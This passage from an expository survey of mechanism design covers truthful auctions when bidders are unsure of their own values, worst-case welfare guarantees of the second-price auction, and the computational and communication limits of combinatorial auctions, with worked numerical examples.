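The loss is smaller on average if values are less extreme. Suppose ten bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000, and each bidder's possible sets are all connected. In a truthful mechanism, a bidder's chance of winning then cannot depend on her own value, so average welfare is at most 500. The highest of the ten values averages 909, so a truthful mechanism can achieve at most 55 per cent of the maximum average welfare. Random assignment achieves this.

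In the 2015 paper, Chiesa and colleagues acknowledge that the relevance of worst cases is debatable, but argue that a mechanism that does well in the worst case can only do better in typical ones. Like their earlier defence of the adversary, this argument supports their positive results more than it supports the limit. But the example with ten bidders shows that a truthful mechanism can lose a great deal of welfare on average too.

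Worst-case scoring can also leave a designer with several mechanisms tied for best. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) addresses this by giving the designer an ordered list of beliefs. The first belief covers only worst cases, and the later ones break ties. Under the strictest version of this criterion, the best auction gives the item to the bidder who values it most. But when candidate sets are connected, no truthful mechanism does this, so no criterion can select one that does.

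### Uncertainty about rivals

When Lopomo and colleagues apply their truthfulness condition to auctions, it has to cover only a bidder's beliefs about her rivals. Their main example is a bidder who puts a weight of 1 − ε on one reference belief and the remaining ε on any other belief. If ε is zero, she has a single belief, and if ε is 1, she considers every belief possible.

In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, even a small ε can change a bidder's best bid. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each bids half her value, the standard equilibrium. If Ann's value is 80, a bid of *b* up to 50 wins with probability *b*/50, and her expected gain of (80 − *b*)*b*/50 is highest at *b* = 40. Now suppose she puts a weight of ε on her rival bidding nothing. Bidding slightly less than 40 barely lowers her expected gain under the reference belief, because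 the curve is flat at its peak, but saves her money if the rival bids nothing. So 40 is no longer her best bid under every belief in the set, however small ε is.

In the second-price auction, she can bid 80 whatever she believes about her rival. Lopomo and colleagues generalise this result to auctions in which a higher type never has a lower chance of winning. They prove that if the beliefs of neighbouring types overlap enough, truthful reporting must be best whatever the rivals' types are. The second-price auction meets this requirement for truthful reporting, unlike the first-price auction.

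Gaps help the designer in their model too. In one of their examples, a buyer always gets the item, and the seller also offers a bet on a public event. Say the buyer pays 15 if the event happens and receives 30 if it does not, so the bet has a positive expected value when the event's probability is below 2/3. Buyers with low values all put the probability below 1/3, and those with high values all put it above 2/3. Low-value buyers therefore accept the bet under every belief in their sets and high-value buyers refuse it, so the seller can tell them apart, much as a posted price separates hobbyists from dealers.

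Lopomo and colleagues (2018) consider a seller who uses such bets to charge each type of buyer her entire gain from trade. With finitely many types, the seller can still do this if uncertainty about buyers' beliefs is small, but not if it is large. The single-item limit is similar because, when values are whole dollars, a small enough inaccuracy leaves the candidate sets separate.

The two groups describe the connection between their models differently. Lopomo and colleagues say that the 2015 auction paper adapts their model to a finite set of types. Chiesa and colleagues emphasise that the mechanism in the earlier model observes the true state of the world. In an auction, that state would include the bidders' true valuations, so the mechanism could simply give the item to the bidder who values it most.

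### Recent work

Recent papers still study uncertainty about other people's beliefs. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, describes a seller who knows the distribution of buyers' valuations but not what buyers believe about one another. If she judges each mechanism by what it would earn under the least favourable beliefs, and a regularity condition holds, she cannot do better than the best dominant-strategy mechanism. Zhou (2025) extends this work to mechanisms that satisfy the truthfulness condition of Lopomo and colleagues, and finds that dominant-strategy voting rules such as generalised majority voting are also optimal for a designer with this kind of uncertainty.

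*Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) uses the same condition and shows that if agents might hold any belief about their rivals, truthful reporting must be best whatever the rivals' types are. If each agent's value also depends only on her own type, truthful reporting must be a dominant strategy. These results give a seller good reasons to use dominant-strategy mechanisms when bidders know their own values, but they do not weaken the limit for bidders who are unsure of theirs.

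*Winner's bliss* (2026) comes closer to modeling uncertainty about one's own value. It describes an item by many attributes, such as the terms of a contract to deliver services to a local government, and each bidder has her own ideal combination of them. She does not know exactly how close the item is to her ideal, and the model represents her partial knowledge by a signal she receives instead of a candidate set.

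## Estimating the loss when bidders know their values exactly

When every bidder knows her valuation exactly, each candidate set has one member and no two sets overlap. VCG then achieves the maximum social welfare in principle, and a seller can easily run it for a single item. With many different items, the seller may be unable to find the best allocation, or even to collect the bids.

Each item can go to any of the *n* bidders or stay unsold, so *m* items allow (*n* + 1)^*m* allocations. Five bidders and 30 items give about 2 × 10²³. VCG has to find the best of these allocations, then find the best allocation again with each bidder left out in turn to set the payments. A bidder who values every bundle of the 30 items separately would have to report more than a billion amounts.

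Finding the best allocation is NP-hard even if each bidder wants only one bundle, as Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham explain in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*. Computer scientists therefore do not expect any algorithm to solve every case in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of items and bidders. They also do not expect a polynomial-time algorithm that always reaches some fixed fraction of the maximum welfare, such as 1 per cent. A seller with many items therefore has to settle for an approximate allocation.

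### Why an approximate allocation breaks VCG

Suppose a seller has a desk and a chair. Ann wants only the pair, which she values at 12. Beth wants only the desk, at 8, and Cora only the chair, at 7. The best allocation serves Beth and Cora, for a welfare of 15. But the seller uses a quick rule that accepts the highest bid first, then the next highest that still fits, and so on, so Ann wins and welfare is 12.

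If the seller now applies the VCG payment formula, Ann pays 15, because the others would get 15 without her and get nothing with her. The furniture is worth only 12 to her, so she would have been better off not bidding.

Beth gains nothing by bidding honestly, but she can gain by exaggerating. If she bids 13 for the desk, she wins it and Cora gets the chair. Without Beth, the rule would have served Ann, and welfare would have been 12. With Beth, the others' welfare is 7, so she pays 5 and gains 3.

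The proof that VCG is truthful relies on the mechanism choosing the best allocation. Beth's utility is still total welfare minus an amount she cannot affect, here 12. But the quick rule does not find the best allocation, so she can raise total welfare from 12 to 15 by lying.

But exaggerating isn't always safe for Beth. If Cora bids only 1, Beth wins with a bid of 13 but pays 12 − 1 = 11 for a desk worth 8 to her. Ann bids 12 in both cases, yet Beth does best by winning the desk in the first and losing it in the second. She therefore has no dominant strategy, even though she knows exactly what the desk is worth to her.

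### A truthful greedy auction

Lehmann and colleagues solved this problem for single-minded bidders. Each of them wants one particular bundle, values anything that contains it at the same amount, and values everything else at zero. The auction has four steps:

1. Each bidder names a bundle and a bid.
2. The seller gives each bid a score, which is the bid divided by the square root of the number of items in the bundle.
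3. Starting from the highest score, the seller accepts every bid whose bundle does not overlap with one already accepted.
4. Each winner pays her critical payment, the lowest bid with which she would still have won. Losers pay nothing.

Here is a run with nine items and five honest bidders:

| Bidder | Items wanted | Bid | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 10 | 10 | Wins, pays 9 |
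| Beth | 1 to 4 | 18 | 9 | Loses |
| Cora | 5 to 8 | 16 | 8 | Wins, pays 12 |
| Dina | 1 to 9 | 21 | 7 | Loses |
| Eve | 8 | 6 | 6 | Loses |

If Ann bid less than 9, Beth would come first and take item 1, so Ann pays 9. Cora pays 6 × √4 = 12, the bid at which her four-item bundle would match Eve's score of 6. Dina also wants Cora's items and has a higher score than Eve, but she doesn't affect Cora's price because Ann blocks her whether or not Cora takes part.

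A bidder's own bid does not affect her critical payment, so bidding her true value is best for the same reason as in the second-price auction. She also cannot gain by naming a different bundle. If she leaves out an item she needs, she can only win a bundle that is worthless to her. If she adds items, her bundle overlaps with at least as many rivals' bundles and she needs a higher bid to reach the same score. For example, Cora would pay 6 × √5 ≈ 13.42 instead of 12 if she also asked for item 9.

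The argument fails for bidders who would accept more than one bundle. Suppose Ann would accept item 9, which she values at 8, instead of item 1, and the seller lets her submit both bids but accepts only one. The seller considers her bid for item 1 first, so she gains 10 − 9 = 1. If she left out that bid, she would get item 9 for free and gain 8.

### The square-root guarantee

In the example, the greedy auction achieves a welfare of 26. The best allocation serves Beth and Cora and achieves 34, so the auction gets 76 per cent of the maximum. With *m* items, the auction guarantees at least 1/√*m* of the maximum, which is a third for nine items. The proof divides the value of the best allocation among the greedy winners.

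1. Take any winner in the best allocation. Either she also wins in the greedy auction, or a greedy winner with at least as high a score blocks her. Assign her to herself in the first case and to that greedy winner in the second.
2. Suppose greedy winner *i* has value *v* and a bundle of *s* items, so her score is *v*/√*s*. Nobody assigned to her has a higher score. A bidder assigned to her who wants *t* items therefore has a value of at most √*t* × *v*/√*s*.
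3. The bundles assigned to *i* do not overlap, because they come from a single allocation. Each contains at least one of her *s* items, so there are at most *s* bundles, and together they contain at most *m* items.
4. The square roots of *s* numbers that add up to *m* have the largest sum when the numbers are equal, and that sum is √(*sm*). The bidders assigned to *i* therefore have a total value of at most √(*sm*) × *v*/√*s* = *v*√*m*.
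5. Adding this up over all greedy winners, the maximum welfare is at most √*m* times the greedy welfare.

The guarantee is close to exact. Suppose there are 100 items, and one bidder wants item 1 at a value of 1.01 while another wants all 100 at a total value of 10. Their scores are 1.01 and 1, so the auction sells only item 1 and welfare is 1.01. Selling everything to the second bidder would have given a welfare of 10.

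Simpler scores do worse. If the seller ranked bids by total amount, a bid of 1.01 for all 100 items would beat 100 separate bids of 1 for one item each. If the seller ranked bids by amount per item, a bid of 1.01 for one item would beat a bid of 100 for all 100. Both rules can yield about 1 per cent of the maximum welfare, compared with 10 per cent for the square-root rule.

Unless standard beliefs about NP-hard problems are wrong, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially larger fraction of the optimal welfare than 1/√*m* for large *m*, even if bidders always tell the truth. The worst-case loss with single-minded bidders therefore comes from computation, and requiring truthfulness adds almost nothing to it. Communication is not an obstacle, since each bidder reports only one bundle and one amount. A seller with unlimited computing power could avoid this loss by running VCG.

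### The cost of communication

Bidders who value many bundles may need too long to describe their valuations, however fast the seller's computer is. How much they need to say depends on how the items interact. In the following classes, a larger bundle is never worth less than a smaller one, and each class contains the ones before it:

- Gross substitutes: raising the prices of some items never makes a bidder drop another item whose price has not changed.
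- Submodular: an item adds no more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one it contains.
- XOS: the bidder has several price lists for the individual items, and a bundle is worth the highest total that any one list gives.
- Subadditive: two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values.
- General: any valuation in which extra items do no harm.

Finding the best allocation takes only polynomial communication for gross substitutes, but it can take an exponential amount for the other classes. The table gives the best known guarantees with polynomial communication, as fractions of the maximum welfare. Fractions that contain *m* leave out constant factors, and logarithms are to base 2.

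| Valuations | Not truthful | Truthful, no lotteries | Truthful, with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1/√*m* | (log *m*)/*m* | 1/√*m* |
| Subadditive | 1/2 | √((log *m*)/*m*) | 1/(log log *m*)³ |
| XOS | 1 − 1/e, or 63% | √((log *m*)/*m*) | 1/(log log *m*) |
| Submodular | Just over 63% | √((log *m*)/*m*) | 1/(log log *m*) |

The first two columns come from *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024). The first column is essentially the best possible for general, subadditive and XOS valuations, even with honest bidders. For submodular valuations, the best possible fraction is between 63 and 82 per cent.

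The guarantee of one half for subadditive valuations comes from an algorithm by Uriel Feige. MacRury, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations*, explain why it works. The algorithm draws a tentative bundle *A* for each bidder and then resolves the conflicts, so each bidder keeps only part of her bundle. The part she keeps contains a random set *R*₁. A second random set *R*₂ has the same distribution, and the two together always cover *A*. Subadditivity implies that the values of *R*₁ and *R*₂ add up to at least the value of *A*. Since their average values are equal, each is worth at least half of *A* on average, and the bidder keeps at least that much.

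Mixing classes of bidders can make the problem harder. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions* studies auctions with both single-minded and subadditive bidders. Its main result for this case is that the largest fraction of the optimal welfare that polynomial communication can guarantee falls from 1/2 to 1/3 as the number of subadditive bidders grows, even though single-minded bidders can describe their valuations in a few words.

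### Truthful mechanisms without lotteries

A seller can make VCG manageable by fixing a shorter list of allocations in advance and choosing the best one on the list. With the usual payments, the mechanism is truthful because an honest report still maximises welfare over the list. In the example with the desk and chair, the list could contain only the allocations that give both items to one bidder. Ann would then win and pay 8. Welfare would still be 12 instead of 15, but Beth could not gain by exaggerating.

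For subadditive bidders, a simple list of allocations guarantees 1/(2√*m*) of the optimal welfare. The list contains every allocation that gives all the items to one bidder and every allocation that gives each bidder at most one item, so each bidder reports only *m* + 1 amounts.

This is enough because the winners in the best allocation fall into two groups, those with at least √*m* items and those with fewer. The first group has at most √*m* winners. If they account for at least half of the maximum welfare, one of them accounts for at least 1/(2√*m*) of it, and the mechanism can give her everything. Otherwise the second group accounts for at least half. By subadditivity, each bidder in that group has one item in her bundle worth at least 1/√*m* of the whole bundle, and the mechanism can give each of them that item.

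Qiu and Weinberg improve this guarantee by a factor of √(log *m*) with a more elaborate list. For general valuations, they divide the items into *k* equal chunks and let a bidder receive any combination of chunks. With 16 items in four chunks, she reports 15 amounts instead of 65,535. They repeat this with many divisions, so that for any *k* items, some division puts each item in a different chunk. The list then includes an allocation that gives the *k* most important items to the right bidders, which guarantees a fraction of about *k*/*m*. Communication stays polynomial if *k* is at most a constant multiple of log *m*, which gives the (log *m*)/*m* in the table.

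With few bidders, the seller can do better by selling everything as one lot in a second-price auction. Like random assignment, this guarantees at least 1/*n* for every class in the table, because the winner values the lot at least as much as the average bidder does.

### Truthful mechanisms with lotteries

For general valuations, randomisation removes most of the welfare loss caused by requiring truthfulness. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) describes an earlier randomised mechanism that guarantees a fraction of order 1/√*m* of the optimal welfare in dominant strategies. Up to a constant factor, this is the best guarantee possible with polynomial communication, even if bidders are honest.

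*Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) gives the best guarantee for XOS and submodular valuations. Bidders arrive in random order. With some probability, the mechanism shows each bidder a price for every remaining item, and she buys her favourite bundle; otherwise it offers all the items as one lot. A bidder's report never affects the prices she faces, so honesty is a dominant strategy whichever method is drawn.

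The new guarantee of 1/(log log *m*) follows a series of improvements from 1/√*m* in 2005 to 1/(log log *m*)² by 2021. For subadditive valuations, MacRury and colleagues report that the best truthful guarantee is still the 1/(log log *m*)³ from 2021.

These guarantees describe what happens as auctions grow, and the constant factors could matter more in an auction of realistic size. With 65,536 items, log *m* is 16 and log log *m* is 4. Ignoring constant factors, both truthful guarantees for subadditive valuations would be 1/64, and the one with lotteries would be better only for larger auctions.

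The kind of question the seller asks also matters. A bidder facing posted prices reveals which bundle she prefers at those prices. Other mechanisms can ask only a polynomial number of questions about what particular bundles are worth. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, truthful mechanisms of this kind for submodular bidders cannot guarantee more than a fraction of order 1/√*m*, although a constant fraction is possible without truthfulness. This bound omits a logarithmic factor, since Qiu and Weinberg's mechanism reaches √((log *m*)/*m*) with such questions. A large loss from requiring truthfulness is therefore proven in this setting, rather than only suggested by a gap between known mechanisms.

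A seller could also give up truthfulness and rely on equilibrium behaviour. The same survey reports that simultaneous first-price auctions, one for each item, guarantee at least 63 per cent of the maximum welfare with XOS bidders. But each bidder then has to anticipate her rivals' bids, which Vickrey's rule was meant to make unnecessary.

### Dominant strategies and ex-post equilibrium

An auction can reduce communication by asking questions in several rounds, so that bidders report only the amounts that turn out to matter. Dominant strategies are then harder to achieve, because a bidder's rivals may react to her answers.

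Dobzinski and colleagues illustrate this with a second-price auction in which bidders announce their bids one after another. Suppose the first bidder's value is 10, and her rivals plan to bid 0 unless she bids exactly 10, in which case one of them will bid 9. If she bids 10, she pays 9 and gains 1. If she bids 11, she pays nothing and gains 10. Honest bidding is therefore not a dominant strategy, because a dominant strategy has to be best against every plan the rivals might have, even a strange one like this. It is still an ex-post Nash equilibrium, because that only requires honest bidding to be best when the rivals also bid honestly, and these rivals do not.

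By the revelation principle, the seller could avoid the problem by asking everyone for a complete report at the same time. Dobzinski and colleagues show how much extra communication this can take. They consider two bidders and two settings in which finding the best allocation is easy:

| Setting | Ex-post equilibrium | Dominant strategies |
|---|---|---|
| *m* identical units, each worth no more than the last | A power of log *m* | At least order *m* log *m* |
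| *m* different items, gross substitutes | A power of *m* | Exponential in *m* |

The entries are the numbers of bits that the bidders must send for the mechanism to reach the maximum welfare.

When the units are identical, the seller can find the best division with few questions by using binary search. To divide 1,000 units between Alice and Bob, the seller first asks Alice for the value of her 500th unit and Bob for the value of his 501st. Alice should get at least 500 units if her value is higher, and fewer if it is lower. Each pair of answers halves the remaining range, so the search ends after about ten rounds, and the seller then charges VCG payments.

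The proof that dominant strategies need more communication is based on the first informative message. Suppose Bob has two possible valuations that call for different first messages, but he should get 400 units under either. His VCG payment is the loss he causes Alice, which is her value for all 1,000 units minus her value for 600. Suppose also that Alice sends the same first message for two of her valuations, but the loss is 50 under one and 70 under the other.

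Alice can now see Bob's message before deciding which valuation to act on. She might choose the one that makes Bob pay 70 if he answers truthfully and the one that makes him pay 50 if he lies. Bob gets 400 units either way, so lying saves him 20, and honesty is not a dominant strategy for him.

To rule this out, Alice's first message must determine the price of 400 units. Almost any other division could be best, depending on Bob's valuation, so her message must also determine nearly all the other prices and therefore reveal almost her entire valuation. The proof uses a family of 2(*m* + 1)^(*m* − 2) valuations, and identifying one of them takes about *m* log *m* bits, or roughly 10,000 bits for 1,000 units.

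The argument assumes that everyone can see every message. Private messages to the seller might help, but Dobzinski and colleagues know of only one case in which they do, an auction with several copies of each item.

When the units are identical, the seller can ask far fewer questions by accepting slightly less than the maximum welfare. Dobzinski and colleagues give a dominant-strategy mechanism that achieves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the maximum, using a number of questions polynomial in *n*, log *m* and 1/ε.

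### The limit without lotteries

Dobzinski and colleagues prove that when the items differ and valuations are general, a dominant-strategy mechanism without lotteries needs exponential communication to guarantee more than 1/*m*^(1 − ε) of the maximum welfare, for any fixed ε above zero. With lotteries, polynomial communication is enough to guarantee a fraction of order 1/√*m*. This was the first proven gap between dominant-strategy mechanisms with and without lotteries.

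The hard case has many groups of bidders. Each group has an exponentially long list of bundles, and each bundle on the list appeals to just one member. Each group also has one special bundle on its list. The special bundles of different groups do not overlap, but almost all the other bundles do, so high welfare requires finding the bidder in each group who wants the special bundle. The bidders do not know which bundle is special, and a short message cannot cover the whole list. Asking them again later does not help enough, because a mechanism without lotteries must make commitments early, as in Alice's case, to keep honesty a dominant strategy.

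Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, showed that for general valuations, if the bidders may send 2^γ bits, the best guarantee without lotteries is of order γ/*m*. With polynomial communication, γ is proportional to log *m*, so the (log *m*)/*m* in the earlier table is the best possible for dominant strategies. A guarantee that does not shrink as items are added would need γ proportional to *m*, which requires exponential communication.

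Qiu also showed that, for gross substitutes, no dominant-strategy mechanism without lotteries that uses polynomial communication can guarantee more than a fraction of order ((log *m*)/*m*)^(1/7) of the maximum welfare. This settled a question that Dobzinski and colleagues had left open. VCG reaches the maximum for these valuations in ex-post equilibrium, also with polynomial communication, so the loss comes entirely from requiring dominant strategies. For XOS valuations, the corresponding limit has an exponent of 1/5. The best known mechanism has an exponent of 1/2, so the exact rate is still unknown.

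These results need many bidders. For two submodular bidders, Qiu gives a dominant-strategy mechanism with lotteries that guarantees 62 per cent of the maximum welfare, up from a previous best of half. It gives away some of the items at random. For each of the others, both bidders report how much the item would add to their bundles, and the one who reports more may buy it at the other's figure. The random part does well when items are close substitutes, and the pricing part when their values add up. But no such mechanism with polynomial communication can guarantee 99.99 per cent, even for two bidders with gross-substitutes valuations.

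As of October 2026, nobody had shown that mechanisms without lotteries face a similar limit for general valuations if they only need an ex-post equilibrium. Such a mechanism might still match the 1/√*m* possible with honest bidders, although the best one known guarantees only (log *m*)/*m*.

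## Using the second-price auction when no dominant strategy exists

A bidder who thinks an item is worth 4, 7 or 21 to her has no best bid in a second-price auction, but she can rule some bids out. For example, she has no reason to bid 2, because bidding 4 is never worse and sometimes better.

Chiesa and colleagues therefore predict only that bidders choose undominated strategies. Matthew Jackson had proposed designing mechanisms around this prediction in 1992, for people who know their own values. The prediction is much weaker than assuming that everyone plays a dominant strategy, because it leaves open which undominated bid each bidder picks. A welfare guarantee must therefore hold for every combination of undominated bids as well as every combination of true values.

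The prediction would be useless if bidders had no undominated strategies. Suppose a bidder can name any positive whole number *k* and buy an item for 1/*k* dollars. She always does better by naming the next number, because the price is lower, so all her strategies are dominated. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if each bidder has finitely many strategies.

Other work assumes that bidders not only avoid dominated strategies but also play an equilibrium. *Information-Robust Optimal Auctions* (Zhang, 2022) considers a seller who wants revenue from two bidders, each with a high or low expected value for the item. The seller does not know what else the bidders may learn about their values. If the bidders play an equilibrium in undominated strategies, a second-price auction with a randomly drawn minimum price gives the seller the highest worst-case revenue. The welfare guarantees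 of Chiesa and colleagues do not require an equilibrium, so bidders need no beliefs about one another.

### Which bids remain

For one item, a bidder's undominated bids are all the bids from her lowest candidate value to her highest. If her candidate values are 4, 7 and 21, a bid of 4 dominates every lower bid and a bid of 21 dominates every higher one.

A bid in between, such as 9, also remains. Suppose some other bid, or a lottery over bids, were never worse than 9.

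- If the highest rival bid is slightly above 9, a bid of 9 loses. The alternative must also lose for certain, because winning would cost her money if her true value is 4.
- If the highest rival bid is slightly below 9, a bid of 9 wins. The alternative must also win for certain, because she would otherwise miss a gain if her true value is 21.

An alternative that always loses to rival bids above 9 and always beats those below 9 is itself a bid of 9, so nothing dominates bidding 9. The same argument works for every bid from 4 to 21.

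This range includes the bid of 4 that a maxmin bidder would make and the bid of 10.67 that a bidder would make by averaging the three candidates. A guarantee that covers the whole range therefore holds whichever of these rules each bidder follows.

The lower and upper limits on bids both matter. *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction* (2026) uses a slightly weaker restriction, under which a bidder may bid anything from zero up to the highest value she considers possible. This restriction alone cannot guarantee any welfare, because a bidder who values the item at 1,000 might bid zero and lose to someone who values it at 1.

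### Several identical units

The Vickrey mechanism for *m* identical units charges a winner for the rival bids she displaces. Her first unit costs the *m*-th highest rival value, her second costs the next value up, and so on. In the earlier example with two units, Ann's rivals report values of 7, 4, 2 and 0, so her first unit would cost 4 and her second 7. She reports values of 10 and 6, so she wins only one unit and pays 4.

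Because the price never falls from one unit to the next and her reported value never rises, she wins exactly the units for which her reported value is above the price (leaving ties aside). Each number in her report works like a bid in a separate second-price auction for that unit.

By Theorem 2 of Chiesa and colleagues (2015), a report is undominated if and only if, for every unit, the reported value lies between the lowest and highest candidate values for that unit.

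They illustrate the theorem with three units. The bidder's candidate set contains every non-increasing valuation within these ranges:

| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate values | 100 to 110 | 95 to 105 | 90 to 100 |
| Her report | 113 | 98 | 80 |
| A better report | 110 | 98 | 90 |

The report (113, 98, 80) is too high for the first unit and too low for the third. Replacing it with (110, 98, 90) changes the outcome in two kinds of cases:

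- If a single rival values every unit at 112, the original report wins one unit for 112, although it is worth at most 110 to her. The better report wins nothing and costs nothing.
- If the rival values every unit at 85, the original report wins two units. The better report also wins the third, which is worth at least 90 to her, for 85.

So (110, 98, 90) dominates (113, 98, 80), as do (110, 98, 80) and (113, 98, 90), which each correct only one of the two mistakes.

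However, moving all three numbers to the top of their ranges, or all three to the bottom, can leave the bidder worse off. If the rival values every unit at 101, a bidder who reports (110, 105, 100) pays 101 for a second unit that may be worth only 95. If the rival values every unit at 105, a bidder who reports (100, 95, 90) wins nothing, while the original report would have won a first unit that may be worth 110. The safe correction is to move only the numbers that are outside their ranges, each to the nearest end of its range.

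The other half of the theorem concerns a bidder whose report has every number inside its range. A rival's report can make the outcome depend on her number for just one unit. With three units, a rival who reports (1,000, *y*, 0) makes her first unit free, prices her second at *y* and makes her third too expensive to win. The argument about the bid of 9 then applies to the second unit alone, so no other report dominates hers.

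Because the theorem applies to each unit separately, an undominated report can understate the bidder's total value. With the earlier candidate set {(78, 60), (80, 50)}, two units are worth at least 130 to the bidder, but she may report (78, 50), which totals 128. Raising the second number to 52 would not be a safe improvement, because she might then pay 51 for a second unit worth 50.

The unit-by-unit argument requires identical units, each worth no more than the last, so VCG for different items needs a separate analysis.

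### The guarantee for one item

Suppose Ann's candidate set runs from 81 to 99 and Beth's from 99 to 121. Both have a fractional inaccuracy of 0.1. Ann is optimistic and Beth is pessimistic, so both bid 99. The seller breaks the tie in Ann's favour. If Ann's true value is 81 and Beth's is 121, welfare is 67 per cent of the maximum.

This is as bad as it can get for δ = 0.1, apart from rounding. With fractional inaccuracy, a bidder's highest candidate is at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times her lowest. Her bid and her true value both lie between the two, so neither can exceed the other by more than this factor. Now compare the winner with any loser:

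1. The winner's true value is at least (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) times her bid.
2. Her bid is at least as high as the loser's bid.
3. The loser's bid is at least (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) times the loser's true value.

The second-price auction therefore guarantees

((1 − δ)/(1 + δ))²

of the maximum social welfare. This is 96 per cent for δ = 0.01, 67 per cent for δ = 0.1 and 11 per cent for δ = 0.5. The factor appears twice because the winner may be too optimistic and the loser too pessimistic. Maxmin bidders are all pessimistic, so for them it appears only once.

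With whole-number bids, rounding can cause a small additional loss, even if bidders know their values exactly. Suppose Ann wins ties and values the item at 5, while Beth values it at 4. Ann may bid 4 instead of 5, because this only matters if Beth bids 5, when Ann would win and pay exactly what the item is worth to her. Beth may bid 5 instead of 4 for a similar reason. Beth then wins, and welfare is 4 instead of 5. In *Knightian Auctions*, Chiesa and colleagues prove that, with any fixed rule for ties, welfare is at least

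((1 − δ)/(1 + δ))² × (the maximum) − 2(1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

The last term is always less than 2, and it disappears if the seller breaks ties at random.

The seller can run the auction without knowing δ, and the guarantee does not depend on the number of bidders. Chiesa and colleagues also prove that no mechanism without lotteries can guarantee noticeably more.

In the earlier example, one bidder has candidate values from 900 to 1,000 and nine others each have the set {14, 15, 16}. A truthful mechanism may achieve only about 11 per cent of the maximum welfare in this case. In a second-price auction, the high bidder bids about 900 or more and the others bid about 16 or less, so the high bidder always wins and the auction achieves the maximum welfare.

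A weaker prediction about behaviour allows a much better guarantee here. A truthful mechanism must treat all the sets in a chain alike because it has to offer every bidder a best report. In the second-price auction, which doesn't offer one, bidders with the neighbouring sets {14, 15, 16} and {15, 16, 17} might both bid 16, but bidders from opposite ends of the chain never bid the same amount.

Menon and Larson (2019), in *Mechanism Design for Locating a Facility under Partial Information*, found a similar contrast in a different problem. A planner must place a public facility on a line, and each person can only give an interval containing her preferred location. If truthful reporting must be very-weakly dominant, no mechanism without lotteries does better than one that always picks the same location. Under a weaker requirement, which they call minimax dominance, some mechanisms do significantly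 better.

### The guarantee for several units

When the inaccuracy is a sum of money, a bidder's reported value for a unit can differ from her true value by at most δ. For *m* units, compare the allocation that the Vickrey mechanism chooses with the best one:

1. The true welfare of the chosen allocation is at least its reported welfare minus *m*δ, because it hands out at most *m* units.
2. The mechanism maximises reported welfare, so the chosen allocation has at least as much reported welfare as the best one.
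3. The reported welfare of the best allocation is at least its true welfare minus *m*δ.

Social welfare therefore falls short of the maximum by at most 2*m*δ.

An example in the 2015 paper shows that the loss can be this large. There are two bidders and δ = 10. Bidder 1 values every unit at either 90 or 100, and bidder 2 values every unit at either 100 or 110. Both report 100 for every unit, and bidder 1 wins all the ties. If the true values are 90 and 110, welfare is 90*m* when it could have been 110*m*. The loss is 20*m*, or 2*m*δ.

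Chiesa and colleagues also consider ten units, each worth a million dollars to a bidder, plus or minus $100. They put the largest loss at $2,000, but a range of plus or minus $100 is $200 wide, so the formula gives $4,000, which is still only about 0.04 per cent of the ten million dollars at stake.

The welfare loss in truthful mechanisms grows with the bidders' values, but the loss in the second-price auction does not. In the earlier example with four bidders and candidate sets of width 2, a truthful mechanism can lose 748.50 or more when the top set runs from 1,000 to 1,002, while the second-price auction never loses more than 4.

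Better information also raises the share of the maximum welfare that the second-price auction guarantees. If surveys reduce the bidders' fractional inaccuracy, δ, from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the guarantee rises from 67 to 96 per cent. It approaches 100 per cent as δ approaches zero, with no jump.

### Comparison with random assignment

Giving the item to a random bidder guarantees 1/*n* of the maximum welfare. The second-price auction guarantees more only if (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) is greater than 1/√*n*, or equivalently if

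δ < (√*n* − 1)/(√*n* + 1).

| Bidders | Guarantee of random assignment | Second-price guarantee is higher if δ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.82 |

For the solar licence, where a firm's inaccuracy could be 0.5 or more, the second-price auction would need at least ten bidders to have the better guarantee.

These figures compare the two mechanisms' worst cases, which occur in different auctions. Random assignment does worst when only one bidder values the item, which is an easy case for the second-price auction. The second-price auction does worst when an optimist narrowly outbids a pessimist.

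Suppose Ann's candidate set runs from 10 to 30 and Beth's from 30 to 90, so δ = 0.5 for both, and Ann wins ties. If both bid 30 and their true values are 10 and 90, the second-price auction achieves 11 per cent of the maximum welfare, while random assignment would achieve 56 per cent on average. With any other pair of undominated bids, Beth wins, and the auction achieves the maximum because she values the item at least as much as Ann does. Random assignment would still give the item to Ann half the time.

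If Ann's set ran from 11 to 33 instead, more pairs of bids could produce the wrong winner, but both bids would still have to be between 30 and 33. So a seller who expects bids near the middle of the candidate sets would have little reason to prefer a random draw here.

Some experimental evidence suggests that bids fall near the middle of a bidder's range of possible values. Banerjee and Shogren (2013), in *Bidding Behavior given Point and Interval Values in a Second-price Auction*, gave some of their student subjects a range of values for an imaginary good and asked each for a single bid. The winner's payoff depended on a value drawn at random from her range. On the whole, these subjects bid the midpoint, which was the expected value.

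If everyone bids the midpoint, the winner's midpoint is at least as high as any loser's. The guarantee for one item then improves to (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), or 82 per cent for δ = 0.1, and the largest shortfall in money drops from 2δ to δ. But the experiment used a single uniform distribution, for which the midpoint is a risk-neutral bidder's best bid, so it does not show how people bid when they have no view of the odds.

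### Other settings where one number describes a bidder

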